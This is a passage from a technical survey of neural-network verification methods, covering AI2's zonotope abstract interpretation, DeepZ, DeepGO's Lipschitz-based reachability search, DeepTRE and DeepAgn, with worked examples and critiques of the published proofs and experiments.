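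The paper illustrates this with four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them is 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3. A zonotope that covers them is

(1 + e1/2 + e2/2, 2 + e1/2 + e3/2),

with each error term in [−1, 1]. A polyhedron is a shape bounded by any finite number of linear inequalities, and here the best one is the quadrilateral with the four points as its corners. An affine function then maps (x1, x2) to (2·x1 − x2, x2), and the task is to prove that the first output y1 is at least −2.

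| Shape | Integer points inside | Lowest y1 after the map | Proves y1 ≥ −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 9 | −3 | no |
| Zonotope | 7 | −2 | yes |
| Polyhedron | 5 | −1 | yes |
| The four points themselves | 4 | −1 | |

The box fails because it includes the corner (0, 3), which the function sends to y1 = −3. That corner was never an input.

### Layers as conditional affine transformations

Gehr and colleagues write every layer as a conditional affine transformation so that they don't have to design a transformer for each kind of layer. Such a function is affine, chooses among several functions by testing inequalities, or is a composition of these kinds of functions. The inequalities can only compare one entry of the vector with zero or with another entry.

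ReLU on entry i has two cases. It leaves the vector unchanged if the entry is at least 0 and sets the entry to 0 if it is negative. A ReLU layer applies this function to each entry in turn. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image and computes the same weighted sum at each position, which is an affine function, and then applies ReLU. For a 4-by-4 image and a 2-by-2 filter, the matrix has 9 rows, one for each position of the filter, and 16 columns, one for each pixel. Each row has the four filter weights in the columns of the pixels the filter covers and zeros elsewhere. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block of the image, needs more cases. A 2-by-2 block has four, one for each entry that might be the largest.

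With layers in this form, an abstract domain has to supply only a description of the empty set and three operations:

- an affine map;
- a meet, which covers the part of a shape that satisfies given linear inequalities;
- a join, which covers two shapes with one.

Affine maps, meets and joins must all be sound, but none has to be exact. Affine maps are exact for both zonotopes and polyhedra. For polyhedra, the meet is also exact, and the join is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains both parts. Zonotopes can lose precision at both the meet and the join, because cutting a zonotope or uniting two of them does not usually give another zonotope.

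### The ReLU step

The paper continues its example by adding a ReLU after the affine function. At that point the zonotope is

(e1/2 + e2 − e3/2, 2 + e1/2 + e3/2).

The first entry ranges over [−2, 2] and the second over [1, 3], so only the first ReLU can change its input. AI2 handles this ReLU in three steps.

First, AI2 splits the shape where the first entry is zero. The exact halves are not zonotopes, so AI2 approximates them by narrowing the range of one error term. It uses e2 in [0, 1] for the half where the first entry is non-negative, and e2 in [−1, 0] for the negative half. Both pieces extend past the cut. For example, the piece for the non-negative half contains a point whose first entry is −1, at e1 = −1, e2 = 0 and e3 = 1.

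Next, AI2 leaves the non-negative piece unchanged and sets the first entry of every point in the negative piece to 0, which flattens that piece into the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3).

Finally it joins the two. The segment already lies inside the non-negative piece, so that piece alone is the result.

The property to prove is that the network chooses class 2, meaning y2 ≥ y1. In the final shape, y2 − y1 = 2 + e3 − e2, which has a minimum of 0, so the proof succeeds with no margin. Two of the four real outputs, (1, 1) and (2, 2), are ties, so the property holds only if a tie counts as class 2. The same shape is too loose to prove that y1 ≥ 0, even though every ReLU output is at least 0, because the overshoot from the split leaves points with y1 = −1 in the shape.

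The same procedure does surprisingly well on the earlier example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). The two neurons' inputs fill a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). With polyhedra, the first ReLU keeps the right half of the diamond and flattens the left half onto the right half's vertical edge. The second ReLU keeps the upper half of the resulting shape and flattens the lower half onto the upper half's horizontal edge. This leaves the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), on which y ranges over exactly [0, 2]. With zonotopes, the split changes nothing, because narrowing an error term would cut off a corner that has to stay. The flattened pieces lie inside the diamond, and the final shape is the diamond itself, which gives −2 ≤ y ≤ 2. The lower bound is poor, but the upper bound is exact and proves that y stays below 2.5.

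The triangle relaxation and the zonotope rule of Singh and colleagues both give a bound of 3 on this network because they relax each neuron's input-output relation separately. AI2's step acts on the whole shape, so it preserves the constraint that the two neurons cannot both be large.

### Keeping several zonotopes apart

A join can lose information, so AI2 can also delay joins by using a bounded powerset domain, in which an abstract element is a collection of up to N shapes that together cover the possible values. Without a limit, each unstable neuron could double the number of shapes, and the analysis would again have to handle the 2^n cases of exact verification. When the collection exceeds N shapes, AI2 therefore joins shapes in pairs, starting with the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centres.

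*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor et al. 2019) gives a small network that can be verified with two zonotopes but not with one. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons, one of them unstable, and two classes, A and B. Class B outscores class A by at least 0.1 on every input. Joining the two zonotopes into one adds a point where both hidden neurons output 2. The network never produces this point, but both classes would score 1.2 there, so the proof fails. If the analysis keeps the two zonotopes separate, class B wins at every point in both, and the proof succeeds.

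### The brightening experiments

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained seven fully connected networks, ranging from 3 layers of 20 neurons to 9 layers of 200, and one convolutional network with four convolutional layers, two max pooling layers and three fully connected layers. The larger of the two convolutional networks had about 53,000 neurons.

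The input regions represent changes in lighting. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. For a bound δ, every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ may take any value from its original one up to 1, independently of the others, and darker pixels stay fixed. In an image with three pixels of values 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9, for example, δ = 0.2 would fix the first and let the other two rise as far as 1. Gehr and colleagues chose 10 images from each dataset and six bounds (0.001, 0.005, 0.025, 0.045, 0.065 and 0.085), which gave 60 properties per dataset.

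On the MNIST convolutional network, boxes proved none of the properties at bounds of 0.025 or more, while zonotopes proved 80 per cent of them at both 0.025 and 0.045. Each verification took at most a minute and a half. On the CIFAR-10 network, verification took up to an hour and zonotopes helped less. At the two largest bounds, they proved the same properties as boxes.

The 9-by-200 MNIST network allows the fullest comparison, because Gehr and colleagues also ran Reluplex on it, with a limit of one hour per property.

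| Method | Properties proved, of 60 |
|---|---|
| Box | 11 |
| Zonotope | 43 |
| Up to 64 zonotopes | 45 |
| Reluplex | 0 |

On the CIFAR-10 network of the same shape, boxes proved 25 properties and zonotopes 35. Most of the gain thus comes from replacing boxes with zonotopes, and 64 zonotopes add little according to the reported totals. Those totals are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 64 zonotopes proved more than a single zonotope at each of the four bounds from 0.025 upwards, which would require at least 47 proofs on the MNIST network. The comparison leaves out polyhedra, the most precise of the three shapes, because they took several days even on the smallest networks.

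On the fully connected MNIST networks, analysis with a single zonotope took less than 10 seconds per property on average, and analysis with 64 zonotopes took at most a few minutes. Reluplex was efficient on networks of up to 600 neurons but slowed sharply on larger ones. On the 6-by-200 network it proved 3 properties, compared with 57 for the 64 zonotopes. When Gehr and colleagues removed the time limit and gave Reluplex properties that AI2 had already proved, it often ran for more than 24 hours.

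The smaller networks provide better evidence about tightness because Reluplex usually finished on them. The two systems proved roughly the same properties, with AI2 proving slightly more because Reluplex sometimes crashed. Since Reluplex is complete, AI2's looseness can't have made it miss many true properties on these networks at these bounds.

It is less clear how far this carries over to other regions. The region for a small δ lies inside the region for a larger one, so the 60 properties amount to ten images tested at six sizes. A success rate of 80 per cent means eight images, and even if the ten were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 44 to 97 per cent. Brightening also leaves most of a typical MNIST image unchanged, since the background is black. In the paper's illustration, a handwritten 8 with δ = 0.085, only 84 of the 784 pixels can change.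 Gehr and colleagues point out that a zonotope can exactly represent noise on every pixel, but their robustness tests did not include such regions.

AI2 did not prove 15 of the properties on the 9-by-200 MNIST network. Not all of these were failures of precision, because Reluplex found counterexamples to some of them.

Anderson and colleagues, who share one author with the AI2 paper, provide a larger test of this point. They had no access to the original AI2 program, so they reimplemented it and ran it on 602 brightening properties across seven networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time per property. Their own system, Charon, combines the same kind of shapes with an attack and splits the input region when neither gives an answer. It solved 84.7 per cent more properties than AI2 with single zonotopes and 59.7 per cent more than AI2 with 64. Part of that lead comes from the attack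 rather than from tighter bounds. The attack showed that 123 of the 585 properties of the fully connected networks were false, and AI2 cannot show that a property is false. The test also showed a limit of the powerset, since AI2 with 64 zonotopes ran out of time on every property of the convolutional network.

### Comparing defences

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare training methods meant to resist attacks. They retrained the MNIST convolutional network with three such defences. GSS adds a penalty to the training loss based on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that moves the input one step in a direction likely to cause an error. Ensemble also uses attacks on other networks. MMSTV trains on images altered by projected gradient descent, the multi-step version of FGSM.

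For each of 20 random images, the input region was the line from the image along the attack's direction, up to a distance δ. A binary search found the largest δ for which AI2 could prove that the label stays constant.

| Training | Average proved δ |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.026 |
| GSS | 0.031 |
| Ensemble | 0.042 |
| MMSTV | 0.209 |

MMSTV had the largest proved bound on all 20 images, so its lead in the average does not depend on a few of them. However, each proof covers only one attack in one direction, so it does not rule out an adversarial example just off that line. A line is also an easy region for a zonotope, because it needs only one error term.

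A network can get a higher bound because its nearest error along the line is further away, or because AI2's shapes fit it more closely. The experiment had no exact solver or attack to distinguish these causes. Gehr and colleagues therefore conclude only that the defences differ in how amenable their networks are to verification with AI2.

### A ReLU rule made for zonotopes

Later in 2018, Singh and colleagues, including three of the AI2 authors, criticised AI2's ReLU step as generic, slow and imprecise. They blamed the join of zonotopes, which takes a lot of computation. Their system, DeepZ, drops both the split and the join. For each unstable neuron it uses the parallelogram rule from the previous section, which leaves the rest of the zonotope unchanged. The work for one neuron grows linearly with the number of error terms.

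The new rule is not tighter in every case. On AI2's own four-point example it gives

y1 = 1/2 + e1/4 + e2/2 − e3/4 + e4/2,

so y2 − y1 can be as low as −0.5 and the proof that AI2 completed now fails. On the example network the new rule's upper bound was 3, against 2 from the split and join. In both examples the flattened piece fits inside the other one, so the join adds nothing. Gehr and colleagues noted that this need not happen, and when it does not, the join has to enlarge the shape.

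The comparison had the opposite result on a trained network. Singh and colleagues used an MNIST network with 610 hidden units and let every pixel vary by up to ε, with ε ranging from 0.005 to 0.030. AI2's poor results there also suggest that the brightening regions were an easier test, since noise on every pixel makes more neurons unstable and each unstable neuron requires another join.

DeepZ's largest results, on properties built from the first 100 test images of each dataset, are these:

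| Dataset and network | Hidden units | ε | Proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST, Skip | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

All of these networks were trained with DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation during training and so produces networks that suit this kind of bound. The table therefore shows how zonotopes perform in favourable cases. On a fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 hidden units, which Singh and colleagues had trained against attacks of size 0.3, DeepZ proved 95 per cent of the properties at ε = 0.04, the largest ε they tried on it. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, training against attacks hardly changed how much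 DeepZ could prove. None of the convolutional networks in these tests used max pooling, which AI2 had handled.

DeepZ also covers sigmoid and tanh, two smooth S-shaped alternatives to ReLU. It encloses the curve between two parallel lines, one through each end point, whose slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at those points. Since neither function is linear anywhere, every neuron whose input can vary adds an error term. On convolutional networks with 4,804 hidden units, at ε = 0.1, DeepZ proved 82 per cent of the properties with sigmoid and 33 per cent with tanh. Its bounds also allow for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which a later section discusses.

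### Zonotopes since then

The same group soon developed a more precise domain, DeepPoly, which *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019) describes as a combination of polyhedra and intervals. Zonotopes are still used, though, largely because they are fast. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) compared boxes, the zonotope-based DeepZ and DeepPoly on an MNIST network with 750,000 queries. On that network, DeepPoly took 8.08 times as long as DeepZ and 9.54 times as long as boxes, so DeepZ took only about 18 per cent longer than boxes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) calls zonotopes a well-established technique for verifying local properties. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) extends AI2's soundness condition and zonotope layers to quantised networks, which store their numbers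 at low precision.

A different extension, described by Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, gives up soundness. It tracks which values are possible and how likely each one is. On AI2's example, it assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of the four real inputs and 0 to the other three integer points in the zonotope. This identifies the points that the zonotope added, but only because the four inputs were known from the start. For continuous regions, Zhang and Wiklicky divide the space into a grid and add up the probability in each cell. To recover individual points, they have to spread each cell's probability evenly, which loses information.

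They describe the result as an average-case picture that is "not safe", unlike the worst-case guarantee of ordinary abstract interpretation. In their MNIST experiment, they reduced each image to 16 blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, with each block entirely dark or entirely bright, and examined which blocks the classifier associates with which digits. This gives some information about what the network has learned, but it does not tighten AI2's bounds or prove robustness for any image.

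## Closing in on the true range from both sides (Ruan et al. 2018)

Gehr and colleagues' shapes bound the output on one side, but the analysis does not show how far that bound is from the true extreme. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) treats the network as a function that cannot change faster than a known rate, and searches for its global minimum and maximum by running it on chosen inputs. At every stage the search has a bound on each side of the extreme, so the user knows the largest possible error and can continue until it is small enough. The number of runs depends on the rate limit, the size of the input region and the number of inputs that may vary. It does not depend on the number of neurons, although each run takes longer on a larger network.

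The rate limit is a Lipschitz constant K. Max pooling, sigmoid, tanh and softmax layers also have such constants, so the method covers networks that Reluplex cannot encode. The program, DeepGO, can bound any Lipschitz function w of the network's outputs. If w is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, a maximum below zero proves local robustness. Since w is continuous and the input region is a box, w takes every value between its minimum and its maximum, so one search for each determines the whole range.

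### The search along one input

Suppose only one input x varies, between two end points, and the task is to find the minimum of w. Evaluating w at a point y limits its value everywhere else:

w(x) ≥ w(y) − K|x − y|.

On a graph, two lines of slope K and −K fall away from each evaluated point, and w cannot go below them. Between neighbouring points a and b the lines meet at

x* = (a + b)/2 − (w(b) − w(a))/(2K),

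at the height

z = (w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2.

With several points, the lines form a saw-tooth curve below w. DeepGO evaluates w at the tip of the lowest tooth, which replaces that tooth with two shallower ones. The lowest remaining tip is a lower bound l on the minimum, and the smallest value of w seen so far is an upper bound u. The search stops when u − l ≤ ε, where ε is a tolerance the user sets. Ruan and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on global optimisation, including a 1972 article by S. Piyavskii.

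Their convergence proof relies on the lower bounds rising without ever passing the minimum. This shows only that the bounds approach some limit, which might be below the minimum. A short calculation completes the proof. The tip x* is a distance (w(a) − z)/K from a. Before the search stops, w(a) is at least u and z equals l, so this distance is more than ε/K, and the same holds for b. All evaluated points are therefore more than ε/K apart, so an interval of length D contains fewer than KD/ε + 1 of them.

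We can apply the procedure to the slice x2 = 0 of the example network, where both neurons receive x1 and so y = 2·ReLU(x1). The steepest slope is 2, so K = 2.5 is valid. To find the maximum, we turn the picture upside down, so that the lines rise from each point and the highest tip is the upper bound.

| Evaluations | New point x1 | y there | Upper bound | Largest y so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
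| 2 | −1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.15 | 2 |
| 4 | −0.14 | 0 | 2.15 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.88 | 2.015 | 2 |

Three evaluations prove that y stays below 2.5 on the slice. The fourth leaves the upper bound at 2.15 because two tips were tied there and it removed only one. After the fifth, the maximum must lie between 2 and 2.015. Interval propagation is also exact on this slice, so the example shows how the method works but not that it improves on earlier ones.

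### Several inputs and the sum of their errors

For more inputs, DeepGO nests one search inside another, using the identity

min over (x1, x2) of w = min over x1 of (min over x2 of w).

The outer search varies x1. It evaluates each x1 by running an inner search that holds x1 fixed and varies x2. With n inputs there are n levels of search, and only the innermost runs the network directly.

On the full example network, the largest y for a given x1 is x1 + 1. With K = 2.5, the outer search evaluates this at −1, 1 and 0.4, finds 0, 2 and 1.4, and obtains an upper bound of 2.45. The inner searches are not exact, so the bound must also include their error. If each stops within 0.04 of the true value, the final bound is 2.49, which proves that y stays below 2.5 on the whole square. The proof takes 143 runs of the network. Although the output is constant in x2 at x1 = −1 and x1 = 1, the search has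 to check this, which takes 65 runs at each point. The inner search at x1 = 0.4 takes 13. Going through the four cases by hand is quicker for a network this small.

Ruan and colleagues prove that if the inner searches are accurate to within ε_y and the outer search stops with its bounds ε_x apart, the true extreme lies within ε_x + ε_y of both bounds. Because the errors add, the total error grows only linearly with the number of inputs. They also describe an adaptive version, which keeps all the inner searches open and continues whichever has the most promising interval.

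As levels are added, the number of runs grows much faster than the error, because each level multiplies the number of runs by up to about KD/ε. With K = 1, pixels ranging over [0, 1] and ε = 0.05 at every level, one level needs at most 20 evaluations, but eight nested levels could need 20^8, or 25.6 billion. A search that finds an extreme early can stop far sooner. Still, this growth is the main objection to the method, and it applies even to networks with a single hidden layer.

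### Hardness counted in inputs

Ruan and colleagues reply that exact solvers face the same kind of growth, but with the number of neurons, which is usually far larger. They claim that their problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs that have to change, and describe this as a lower complexity than constraint solvers have.

Their hardness proof again encodes 3-SAT. An input of 1 stands for true and −1 for false. Two neurons, ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v), represent each variable and its negation, and one neuron per clause adds the clause's three terms. The function w is the largest of the negated clause values. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the minimum of w is −1 or lower. If none does, every input leaves at least one clause at zero, so the minimum is 0. The paper states that the formula is satisfiable exactly when w cannot reach 0. This is wrong because w is 0 whenever all inputs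 are 0. With the corrected statement, the proof works and shows that even finding the minimum to within 0.4 is hard.

The other half of the claim, that the problem is in NP, has a more serious gap. The published argument relies on guessing which inputs must change and in what order, then optimising them one at a time, which can miss a joint optimum. For example, a ReLU network can compute the function min(x1, x2) − 0.1(x1 + x2) on [0, 1]², which has its maximum of 0.8 at (1, 1). Starting from (0, 0), raising either input alone lowers the value, so optimising one input at a time never reaches that maximum. Sälzer and Lange give a valid proof for ReLU networks by guessing the active neurons and solving a linear program.

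The hard networks in the reduction grow in both inputs and neurons, so the theorem does not show that either number affects difficulty more than the other. In practice, DeepGO has the advantage over constraint solvers when a few inputs vary in a large network, but constraint solvers may do better when many inputs vary in a small one.

### What DeepGO could analyse

Ruan and colleagues first tested DeepGO on networks with two inputs and one output, each input ranging over [0, 10]. They compared it with Reluplex and with SHERLOCK, a tool that finds output ranges by alternating local search with mixed-integer programming.

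| Hidden layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

On average DeepGO was 36 times as fast as SHERLOCK, but almost all of that advantage comes from the last two networks. On the other four together it was about twice as fast. Ruan and colleagues ran DeepGO on a notebook computer and took the competing times from the SHERLOCK paper, where they were measured on a 23-core workstation, so the hardware difference works against DeepGO. However, Ruan and colleagues trained their own networks on the SHERLOCK data, so the programs may not have analysed the same weights. The exact speedups are therefore less convincing than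 the overall pattern. DeepGO's time did not rise steadily with the number of neurons, while the other tools' times mostly did. These networks also have two inputs, which is close to the best case for a nested search. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five, DeepGO took about as long as a branch-and-bound solver and less time than Reluplex.

The image experiments used seven convolutional networks with 5 to 19 layers, trained on MNIST digits that Ruan and colleagues had shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They hand-picked four groups of eight pixels and tested each group on 20 images per network, for a total of 560 analyses. In each analysis, the eight pixels could vary anywhere from black to white while the other 188 stayed fixed. No network was safe in all of its cases, and the same pixel groups tended to be vulnerable in different networks.

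In one case the network classified an image of a zero correctly with 99.95 per cent confidence. DeepGO calculated that changes to the chosen pixels could move this confidence only between 74.36 and 99.98 per cent. No other class can exceed 25.64 per cent, so the label cannot change. For an image of a nine, the range was 94.2 to 100 per cent on one network and 1.8 to 100 per cent on another. On the second network, the search also produced an altered image that the network classified as an eight.

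These ranges allow for an error of 0.05. Under the paper's definition, this tolerance covers the whole result, so the lowest confidence for the zero would be at least 69.36 per cent and the proof would still hold. If the tolerance were 0.05 at each of the eight levels, the errors could add up to 0.4. The confidence for the zero might then fall to 34.36 per cent, low enough for another digit to have a higher confidence.

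Ruan and colleagues conclude that DeepGO can handle networks with millions of neurons. The design supports this conclusion when few inputs vary, but their largest tests are on small digit images, and they leave large image classifiers to future work.

### Where the constant comes from

Every bound above depends on K. If K is larger than necessary, the bounds are still correct, but DeepGO takes longer to tighten them. If K is too small, w can dip below the saw-tooth curve, which would make the lower bound false.

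One can compute a safe K from the weights by multiplying the norms of all layers, because a ReLU layer with weight matrix W cannot stretch distances by more than the norm of W. For sigmoid layers, Ruan and colleagues use half the norm, although a quarter would be enough, and for tanh layers they use the full norm. Their softmax formula uses the layer's inputs where it should use the outputs, so it gives a constant near zero for inputs near zero, even though softmax is steep there. The correct partial derivatives are at most 1/4 in absolute value.

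Multiplying norms is quick but gives a very loose bound, for the same reason intervals did. In the example network, moving x2 by t moves both neurons' inputs by t. Adding the sizes of these changes allows the output to change by 2t, but the neurons move in opposite directions and the slope never exceeds 1. The error compounds over layers, and the norm-product bound that Weng and colleagues tested was far weaker than Fast-Lin's. Even a factor of two matters in a nested search, because doubling K can double the number of runs once for each input, which multiplies it by 256 for eight inputs.

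Ruan and colleagues therefore re-estimate K as they go, from the slopes between neighbouring evaluated points:

K = η · max |w(y_j) − w(y_(j−1))| / |y_j − y_(j−1)|, with η > 1.

They argue that this "does not compromise the convergence", since the largest observed slope approaches the true maximum slope as the points fill the interval, and η then raises K above it. But the search stops after finitely many points, and it samples where the current bound is lowest. An estimate that is too small can make a region look safe, which can stop the search from sampling there.

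The rule fails badly on the slice x1 = 0 of the example network. There y = ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2) = |x2|, which equals 1 at both end points. The slope between those points is 0, so the rule sets K = 0. The lower bound and the smallest value seen are then both 1, and the search stops with a minimum of 1. The true minimum is 0, at x2 = 0. With K = 1.5, the first lower bound would have been −0.5, and the next evaluation would have found the minimum.

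A program can avoid this particular failure by starting from a positive K or from more points. No starting rule removes the general problem, because a network can always have a narrow dip between the sampled points. The paper does not state which constants its experiments used. If the searches on digits used estimated constants, the confidence ranges are proven only if those estimates were large enough. Without that assurance, the ranges are numerical estimates, although each end is known to be reachable because the search found an altered image that produces it.

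### Counting changed pixels

With DeepGO, the pixels that may change must be specified in advance. A companion method addresses how many pixels an attacker has to change, anywhere in the image. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) measure distance by the number of altered pixels, the Hamming distance, and let each altered pixel take any value. In a shorter conference version, they name the program DeepTRE and suggest that this distance is a good proxy for attacks such as a sticker on a street sign.

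DeepTRE starts with t = 1 and considers every set of t pixels. For each set, it tries a grid of values, runs the network on all the resulting images and records the largest drop in confidence in the original class. If the image with the largest drop keeps its label, DeepTRE raises the lower bound to t. To find an upper bound, it applies the most damaging changes one after another until the label changes, then undoes any that were unnecessary. It then moves on to t + 1. A graphics processor can run the images in large batches, but their number soon becomes unmanageable. With the grid step of 0.25 used in the experiments, or four values per pixel, a 28-by-28 image requires about 3,100 runs for t = 1, 4.9 million for t = 2 and 5.1 billion for t = 3. Ruan and colleagues stopped at t = 2 on full-size digits and at t = 3 on 14-by-14 ones.

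For many images that was enough, because the networks were so fragile. On 5,300 of the smaller digits, the estimated average distance to a misclassified image was 1.97 pixels after the first round and 2.1 at the end. The first round took under 0.1 seconds per image. On an image chosen as a bad case, the bounds were 26 pixels apart after the first round and 1 pixel apart after the second. The upper bounds also make a strong attack. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 2.62 changed pixels, fewer than any of the five attack and search tools in the comparison.

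DeepTRE also ran on five large ImageNet classifiers, using one photograph and t = 1. For AlexNet the bounds met at 2 pixels. For VGG-16 the estimate was 15 pixels, but a search over single pixels can prove only that changing one pixel is not enough to change the classification, so most of that estimate reflects how hard it was to find an attack.

The lower bounds are weaker than the paper claims. Ruan and colleagues prove that if K is a Lipschitz constant and ε the grid step, the grid minimum differs from the true minimum by at most K times the length of a vector whose entries are all ε/2. Their label check leaves no margin for this error, so a misclassified image may lie between two grid points. The check also looks only at the image with the largest drop in the original class's confidence, a flaw that a finer grid would not fix. With three or more classes, that image may keep its label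 while another is misclassified. Suppose one change leaves confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another leaves 0.45, 0.55 and 0, with the original class listed first. The first change causes the larger drop but keeps the label, while the second changes it. The proof assumes that this cannot happen. A sound version would have to bound each rival class's lead over the original class and require a margin larger than the grid error. The upper bounds do not have these problems, because each comes with a misclassified image that anyone can check.

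### Searching without access to the weights

*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) extends DeepGO's search to networks whose weights the user cannot see. The program, DeepAgn, uses only the confidence values the network returns. It finds the output range by the same nested search and then uses binary search to find the maximum safe radius. The method also covers recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed part of their output back in. Zhang and colleagues unroll this loop into ordinary layers. For a sequence of fixed length, this gives a feed-forward network, which they prove is Lipschitz continuous.

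On four recurrent networks for MNIST, DeepAgn gave average safe radii between 21 and 40 times those of POPQORN, a verifier that encloses each nonlinear step between planes. On one of these networks, the figures were 0.5227 for DeepAgn and 0.0198 for POPQORN, compared with 0.8427 for an attack. On one type of recurrent network, lengthening the input sequence from 4 steps to 56 raised DeepAgn's average time only from 254 to 314 seconds.

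The radii do not carry the same guarantee, because POPQORN derives its bound from the weights, whereas DeepAgn estimates K from observed slopes by DeepGO's rule. When Zhang and colleagues fixed K at different values, the program reported a false safe radius at K = 0.1 and the correct radius at K of 1 or more, though larger values made it slower. If a network's weights are hidden, no finite number of runs can prove that K is large enough, because another network could give the same outputs at every sampled input and have a sharp dip somewhere between them. The guarantee therefore holds only if someone with access to the weights, such as the network's owner, supplies K.

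The limit on inputs also remains. Zhang and colleagues report that running time grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary. They varied seven of the 8,000 input values in an audio example, finding a safe radius of 0.1591, and six pixels in an example with scanned words. Neither analysis rules out an attack that changes other parts of the input.

### Proving a constant

If the weights are available, a proved constant can replace the estimated one. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) note in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that finding the smallest valid K is NP-hard. But a search like DeepGO's only needs an upper bound on it, and can use a different bound for each part of the input region.

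We can get such a bound by enclosing the network's derivative. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. For an unstable neuron, we can let the slope be any number s between 0 and 1. In the example network, the derivative with respect to x1 is s1 + s2, which lies in [0, 2], and the derivative with respect to x2 is s1 − s2, which lies in [−1, 1]. The resulting constants, 2 and 1, are exact, and the second is half the value we got by multiplying norms. With K = 1, the search on the slice x1 = 0 starts from a lower bound of 0 and finds the true minimum at its next evaluation.

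In deeper networks these enclosures become loose too, because they treat the slopes of different neurons as independent. Splitting the input region tightens them, since fewer neurons are unstable in a small box, and the search can then use a smaller K in each part. Verifiers can also round every interval outwards so that rounding errors cannot make K too small. A sound version of DeepGO therefore needs to over-approximate the network's slopes, though not its outputs. If that over-approximation is loose, the final range can still be tight, but the search needs more runs to reach it. The factor by which the runs increase multiplies with every input that is free to vary.

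## Searching a grid of altered images (Wicker et al. 2018)

DeepGO can vary only a few pixels at a time. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017; conference version 2018) lets any pixel change, but only in steps of a fixed size τ. The altered images then form a finite grid, and the task is to find the one nearest to the original that the network misclassifies. Like DeepAgn, the method is black-box, meaning it uses only the confidence values the network returns.

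Given a Lipschitz constant for the network, searching every point of a fine enough grid could prove the network robust. In practice the grid is far too large to cover, so the search stops early and works as an attack, which can find adversarial images but cannot prove robustness.

### Choosing pixels without access to the weights

Wicker and colleagues pick out distinctive parts of the image with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), an older computer-vision algorithm that uses no neural network. Someone who knows the network's weights could instead calculate which pixels affect the output most. SIFT blurs the image by increasing amounts, subtracts each blurred copy from the next, and marks points that are lighter or darker than all their neighbours. It repeats this on smaller copies of the image. Each marked point, or keypoint, has a position, a size and a response strength, which depends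 on how consistently the point stands out at different scales.

Keypoints leave out many pixels, so the method centres a Gaussian distribution on each keypoint, with a spread equal to the keypoint's size and a weight proportional to its response strength. The resulting Gaussian mixture gives every pixel some chance of selection, with higher chances near strong keypoints. If an image had two keypoints with strengths 3 and 1, the search would initially choose the stronger one three times in four.

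This assumes that the parts of an image that matter to human vision also matter to the network. Wicker and colleagues consider the match imperfect, so the search adjusts its choices based on which changes turn out to affect the network's output.

### The game and the tree search

Wicker and colleagues describe the search as a game in which two players take turns. Player I chooses a keypoint, and player II chooses pixels near it and whether to raise or lower them by τ. A play ends when the network misclassifies the image or when the image is more than a distance d from the original. The reward is 1 divided by the distance from the original. If distance is the number of changed pixels, a misclassification with 5 changed pixels earns a reward of 0.2, and one with 10 earns 0.1.

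Player I tries to maximise the reward, while player II can cooperate, oppose player I or move at random. When both players cooperate, the best play leads to the nearest misclassified image on the grid, so the game is a minimisation in two steps. The goal of all the experiments was this cooperative result.

The game tree, in which each branch is one change to the image, is too large to search in full. Wicker and colleagues estimate about 1000^20 states (roughly 10^60) for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and 50,000^100 (roughly 10^470) for the larger photographs in ImageNet. They therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs, which explores a small part of the tree and concentrates on promising branches.

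Each round starts at the original image and follows existing branches to the edge of the explored tree. The program adds the next possible moves there, plays on at random from each new image until the play ends, and passes the reward back along the path. To choose among branches, it computes a score for each one:

average reward + √(2 ln n / n_j),

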